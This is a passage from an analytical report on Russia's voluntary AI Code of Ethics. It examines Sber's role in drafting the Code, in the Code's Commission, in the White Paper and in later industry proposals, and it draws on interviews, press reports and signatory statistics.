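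No full draft of the Code seems to be public, but there are traces of one in two sources. At the Civic Chamber, Neznamov said that people could and should introduce AI "immediately" where it would do good. He also mentioned truthfulness about "successes and failures in application". The signed Code has neither phrase. A box in Kommersant's November 2021 supplement does mention successes and failures, and it lists eight principles, while the article beside it describes six. The box probably comes from an earlier version of the Code. Its two extra principles were that AI and its ethics have no borders, and that ethical principles develop as new knowledge and challenges appear.

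The lost reference to failures matters more than the missing principles, because companies would have found it uncomfortable to publish their failures. None of this early wording matches Sber's five principles. The idea that ethics should develop resembles Gref's promise to improve Sber's text, but it is too common to be evidence of who wrote it. Tatyana Matveeva, an official in the presidential administration, also wanted the Code to remain open to revision.

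### Common sources

Both documents refer to the National Strategy, which originally had seven principles for AI, listed by Kharitonova. Three of them, on human rights, safety and transparency, cover much of what Sber's principles and the Code have in common. A fourth, technological sovereignty, means preferring Russian technology, and helps to explain why the Code mentions a national school of AI. But the strategy also includes support for competition, which fits poorly with the Code's fifth principle.

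Putin's 2019 speech may also have influenced both texts. He said that "human beings are the highest value", and the Russian original of the Code's first clause uses almost the same words about people, their rights and their freedoms. Article 2 of Russia's constitution is an older source for the phrase. Putin also warned against inventing technology for its own sake, and Sber declared that adopting AI is "never an end in itself". It seems more plausible that these lines came from Putin than that one company copied another or the Alliance copied Sber.

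Foreign lists had already covered the rest. The principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 include transparency and explainability, security and safety, accountability, and fairness, which are close to Sber's headings. In *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues (2021) reviewed the work of non-profit organisations around the world and found that no principle appeared in all the guidelines, but more than half mentioned transparency, fairness, impartiality, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Any two AI codes from 2021 would probably have overlapped on most of these subjects, even if they were written independently.

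### Sber's influence or the industry's

Outside analysts mostly describe the Code as a collective effort. Abramova and her colleagues at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university, write that it followed a year of preparation and a search for compromise between the state, academia and business. MGIMO signed the Code, so their account isn't fully independent. Kharitonova credits "leading companies" in the plural with starting the work, and points out that the result resembles the approach of other leading AI countries.

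The most critical study is Papyshev and Yarime's *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence*, a peer-reviewed article based on 50 interviews with Russian policymakers, company representatives and academics. They found that large technology companies had strongly influenced the country's rules on AI and used that influence to remove concrete regulatory measures. They call the outcome a "regulatory gift", which the government gave deliberately because it thought helping local innovation would serve the public better than stricter consumer protection. They see a risk of "ethics washing", where companies use unenforceable principles to look responsible.

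Papyshev and Yarime's argument fits the Code's soft wording, the exemption in clause 1.4 and comments by some of the signatories. Andzhey Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft called the signing "in a good sense" an advertising campaign and warned that coercion would kill everything good about it. Krainov said that the Code let companies tell society "we are good". Gazprom Neft and Yandex had as much to gain from voluntary rules as Sber did. The interviews by Papyshev and Yarime therefore support the view that big companies shaped the Code to suit themselves, but they don't single out Sber.

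## Sber's part in running the Code and in later rules

The Code's clauses are softly worded, so much depends on how the Commission, which dates from 2022, interprets them. A Sber executive chairs the Commission and another Sber employee is its executive secretary, but Sber has only one of its 23 seats.

### From application to ethics officer

Joining the Code takes little effort. The procedure, mostly as AI Alliance describes it on the Code's website, runs like this:

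1. The applicant fills in an online form, signs it electronically and emails it to the Alliance, which provides the Commission's secretariat. The form asks for contact details, not for evidence of how the applicant uses AI.
2. The Commission approves the application and adds the organisation to a public register.
3. The new signatory has two months to appoint an ethics officer or set up an internal ethics commission.
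4. Signatories can help to write recommendations and join working groups, which the ethics officers can also create.
5. Anyone can use the website to ask the Commission a question or report an unethical use of AI. The Commission promises a reply and publishes its answers to the most important questions.

### Sber's seats on the Commission

Andrey Neznamov, who heads Sber's Center for Human-Centered AI, was chairman of the Commission by 2024 and still held the post in November 2026. He was first on the list of the original ten members, though AI Alliance's website did not name a chairman at the time. Sofia Fokina, from the same centre, was executive secretary in 2024 and still was in April 2026, but she is not one of the 23 members. A secretary normally prepares meetings and papers, so Sber probably has more control over what the Commission discusses than over how it votes.

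The Commission has more than doubled in size since 2022, but Sber still has one seat. Yandex and MTS have one each, while the Alliance's other three founders have none. Six members work at universities, and another is the Alliance's first deputy director. Others come from the Skolkovo Foundation (which supports technology companies), the legal profession, telecoms and medical technology. Nobody represents a consumer or patient organisation, which is a serious gap in a body that takes complaints about AI.

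Sber's staff belong to five of the seven working groups, and Neznamov belongs to four, but Sber does not lead any of the seven. Alexander Krainov of Yandex heads the group on best practices. Anna Abramova of MGIMO and Daria Chirva of ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, lead the work on assessing risks.

Large companies were more prominent in an early group on recommendation services, which choose the news, films or goods to show someone. Sber had the most members, with five of the 33 (counting those from its delivery service Sbermarket), while MTS had four and Yandex three. The group's leaders came from MTS and an association of online video companies. These companies were therefore helping to draft ethical advice about their own products.

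The Commission held an election in 2024, and the organisers counted the votes on 26 July. The Alliance's short notice of the result omits who could vote, who stood and how many votes each candidate received, so it is unclear whether Neznamov got his post through the signatories, the other members or an agreement among the large companies.

### The White Paper

The Commission's most ambitious publication is *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (Neznamov, 2024), which answers 42 questions, such as whether AI could replace a judge and whether students may use it to write coursework. Each answer comes with some mix of recommendations, reasons, practical examples, foreign laws and expert comments. In the preface, the authors call the book a starting point for discussion and admit that its ideas may not convince some readers.

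Sber had a much larger role here than its single seat would suggest. Neznamov was editor-in-chief, and Fokina and Irina Cheremnykh, also from Sber's centre, were two of the other three editors. Krainov was the scientific editor. The 32 contributors (Avakian, Byrdin and colleagues) include five people from the centre, more than from any other employer. The rest are mostly academics, doctors, lawyers and people from other technology companies.

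### Telling people they are dealing with AI

The fourth question in the White Paper is whether people should always know that they are interacting with AI. The Code encourages disclosure only in some cases. The White Paper says disclosure is desirable but should not be a universal requirement.

The advice to developers includes never passing off a machine as a real person and answering honestly when a user asks. Disclosure should be explicit, clear and obvious, although the advice also allows a statement in the user agreement or privacy policy, which few people read. Under the advice, no notice is needed in an online map, where users only want a good route, or on a smart speaker, which is obviously a machine.

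The White Paper is less convincing when it argues that disclosure can be undesirable. It says that drawing attention to AI in urgent services, such as medical appointments, could make people distrust the service and lose its benefits. But some patients have good reason to be wary, and the White Paper also notes that people may want to share private health information only with a human. It cites a 2024 Sberbank survey in which only 35% of respondents would entrust AI with improving mental and physical health, and concludes that users should know about AI in such areas. A clinic could therefore cite the White Paper to justify either telling patients about its use of AI or not telling them.

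In the same survey, 62% of respondents trusted AI chatbots. The authors infer that disclosure in customer service usually depends on the company's goals and the context. This doesn't follow, because someone can trust chatbots in general and still want to know when they are talking to one. The conclusion is convenient for the bank that supplied the survey, which has millions of customers. It is also convenient for Yandex, whose voice assistant, Alice, will say in spoken conversations, if asked, that a neural network generates its answers.

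None of the four experts quoted on this question argues for hiding the use of AI from users. Konstantin Vorontsov, a professor at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, says a chatbot must identify itself as a machine at the start of a conversation. Vladislav Arkhipov, a law professor who now sits on the Commission, wants disclosure wherever AI affects people's rights and legitimate interests, and thinks such cases are more common than they might seem.

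Neznamov and the other editors deserve credit for printing these views, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not changed its answer on the Code's website. The central bank's code for finance is stricter on this point.

### Model rules for companies' ethics committees

The Alliance also offers signatories model rules for an internal AI ethics committee, which each company can adapt. Under these rules, every committee member is an employee and the committee meets at least once a quarter. The ethics officer can request a meeting. The committee's decisions bind all staff.

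These rules are some of the better evidence of Sber's influence. The model committee has versions of the main tasks that Sber gave its own working group in 2021, such as considering disputed questions and examining risks. However, the document has no named author, and many companies give their compliance committees similar work.

The model also provides some of the procedure missing from the hypothetical case of the regional loan applicants. Suppose the lender has a committee of nine. Six members must take part, and four of those six could vote to withdraw the scoring model. But the chairman could veto the result and leave the question unresolved. The rejected applicants would have no right to speak or even to learn the committee's decision.

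The Commission would have some oversight, because the committee must report its membership within 30 working days and, if the Commission asks, give full information on its decisions about compliance with the Code. If the lender were Sber, though, the Commission overseeing it would have a chairman and an executive secretary from Sber. Members of a company's committee must stand aside when they have a conflict of interest, but it is unclear whether the Commission follows the same rule.

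### What 1,294 signatures measure

The Code has grown quickly, but unevenly:

| Date | Signatories | Of which foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | About 30 | Not stated |
| November 2023 | Over 330 | 27 |
| September 2024 | 820 | Not stated |
| 2025 | Over 900 | Over 80 |
| April 2026 | 1,294 | Not stated |

More than half of the Code's 820 signatories in September 2024 had joined at a single technology congress. DataGuidance's *Russia* reports that 423 signed there, citing a government centre for AI development. That leaves 397 earlier signatories, although the Alliance had already announced a total above 400. A few organisations may have withdrawn, or one of the counts may be imprecise.

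Signing requires little, so the number of signatories mainly shows how well the Alliance, Sber and the state can recruit. The number with an ethics officer or a working committee would be more useful. The Commission should have at least some of that information if companies follow the model rules, but the Code's website doesn't include it.

The site has about 50 news items, and roughly half are announcements of new signatories. None contains a report of the Commission upholding a complaint, ruling against a signatory or removing one, though the Commission may deal with complaints privately. One working group is responsible for assessing whether signatories comply. Andrey Kuleshov, an analyst from outside Sber, heads it, and Neznamov is a member. There is no public sign that the group has found any company at fault. Good behaviour gets more publicity than bad, since the organisers hold public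 award ceremonies for AI ethics.

The government still finds the Code useful. At a signing in November 2023, Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko called it Russia's first tool of soft regulation, AI Alliance Russia reported. In September 2026 he cited it in a lecture to argue that people must remain responsible for decisions based on AI advice, according to the state broadcaster RT.

### The Code abroad

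Organisations from Belarus, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Cuba were among the early foreign signatories, and 15 foreign companies joined at a Russia–Africa forum in 2023. The largest known foreign group joined in 2025, when 33 organisations from 22 countries signed at one event. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) quotes Neznamov as saying the signings confirmed "the global demand for ethical standards in AI". He was speaking both for Sber and as secretary general of the AI Alliance Network, the Alliance's international arm.

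"Global" is an exaggeration. The Code's International Expert Council has 40 members from 23 countries, 12 of them African, but none of those listed comes from China, India or the United States. Many members run small technology or consulting firms. The council is working on an international document about how different cultures apply ethical principles to AI. Fadwa AlBawardi, who runs a Saudi consultancy, and Sergey Kladko of Neimark University head the council jointly. Neznamov and Fokina are two of its three Russian members, so Sber is better represented on the council than on the Commission.

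### Religious leaders and the "National Commission"

The Commission also has an Advisory Council, which includes representatives of what it calls Russia's traditional religions. The *AI Ethics Advisory Council* page listed 30 people in April 2026. Twenty-two were members of the Commission and another was Fokina, its secretary. The other seven were a mufti, a rabbi and five people connected with the Russian Orthodox Church. The religious members were too few to outvote the Commission's members, though the council only advises and may rarely need to vote.

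On 28 November 2026, Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank met Archpriest Alexander Abramov, secretary of the Church's commission on bioethics and high technology, during the AI Journey conference. Neznamov also attended. According to the Orthodox news site Radonezh, Abramov said that the Church and Sber had been cooperating through the "National Commission" on AI ethics and a "jointly organised" Advisory Council.

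The "National Commission" is another name for the Commission, which Neznamov and his colleagues used in the preface to their 2024 White Paper. It is separate from the presidential commission on AI. Abramov, a leading outside partner, treated work with the Commission as cooperation with Sber and evidently saw little difference between the two.

Much of the conversation was about Sber's own products. РИА Новости's *"Сбер" и РПЦ обсудили на AIJ совместную деятельность* (2026) reports that Abramov wanted Russian generative models to reflect spiritual and moral values correctly. Vedyakhin said that Sber promotes a "sovereign" model, meaning one that its developers have trained, tuned and censored from the beginning. He said that a Chinese, an American and a Russian model would give three different answers to the same question, "but we know where the truth is". This is hard to reconcile with the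 Code's aim of protecting people's free will and cognitive abilities, especially since the Commission's chairman was in the room.

### Sber's proposals in 2026

In August 2026 Sber also proposed a council outside the Alliance to write common standards for using AI in software development, RB.RU reported. The Digital Ministry supported the idea, and 25 company representatives had joined by 9 September, according to CNews' *Представители 25 российских компаний вошли в Совет по генеративной разработке ПО* (2026). Kirill Menshov, who runs Sberbank's technology division, became chairman.

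Menshov argued for the council in October, saying that each company was deciding for itself which tasks to give AI agents (programs that carry out work on their own), how to check the results and when to keep a human involved. He wanted clear requirements for quality and security, comparable measures of performance and principles of responsibility, according to Monavista Daily, which cited Sber's press service.

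CNews reported, from information supplied by Sberbank, that by 4 December the council had more than 70 experts from over 30 companies, six working groups and its first practical tools. The council had existed for about three months, although the headline described these as the results of its first year. In November, ComNews had reported that a council on AI in software development, also Sber's idea and led by Menshov, had started work at APKIT, an association of IT companies. This may be the same council under another name.

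Sber's role is much clearer here than in the drafting of the Code, because it proposed the council and supplied the chairman. The council shows that Sber can bring competitors together and win a ministry's support without going through the Alliance, but not that the other companies will adopt the council's standards.

A second proposal came from SberInsurance, the group's insurance company. In November, its director of medical insurance, Natalia Kharina, called for a single code on AI in that industry, according to the technology publisher Open Systems. It would have five principles:

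- Insurers keep clients' personal and medical data confidential.
- They define which tasks they can and cannot leave to algorithms.
- Their use of AI does not lead to unjustified refusals or delays in treatment.
- They regularly check algorithms for errors and bias.
- Clients can understand how AI affects a decision, who is responsible for it and how to appeal.

The Alliance had presented an ethics code for AI in medicine in 2025, but Kharina's proposal covers the insurer's decisions as well as the doctor's. It is far more specific than Sber's five principles from 2021, which do not offer customers an explanation or an appeal. SberInsurance still has to agree the text with the rest of the industry. The code would cover medical insurance but not the loans that Sber's models approve or reject.
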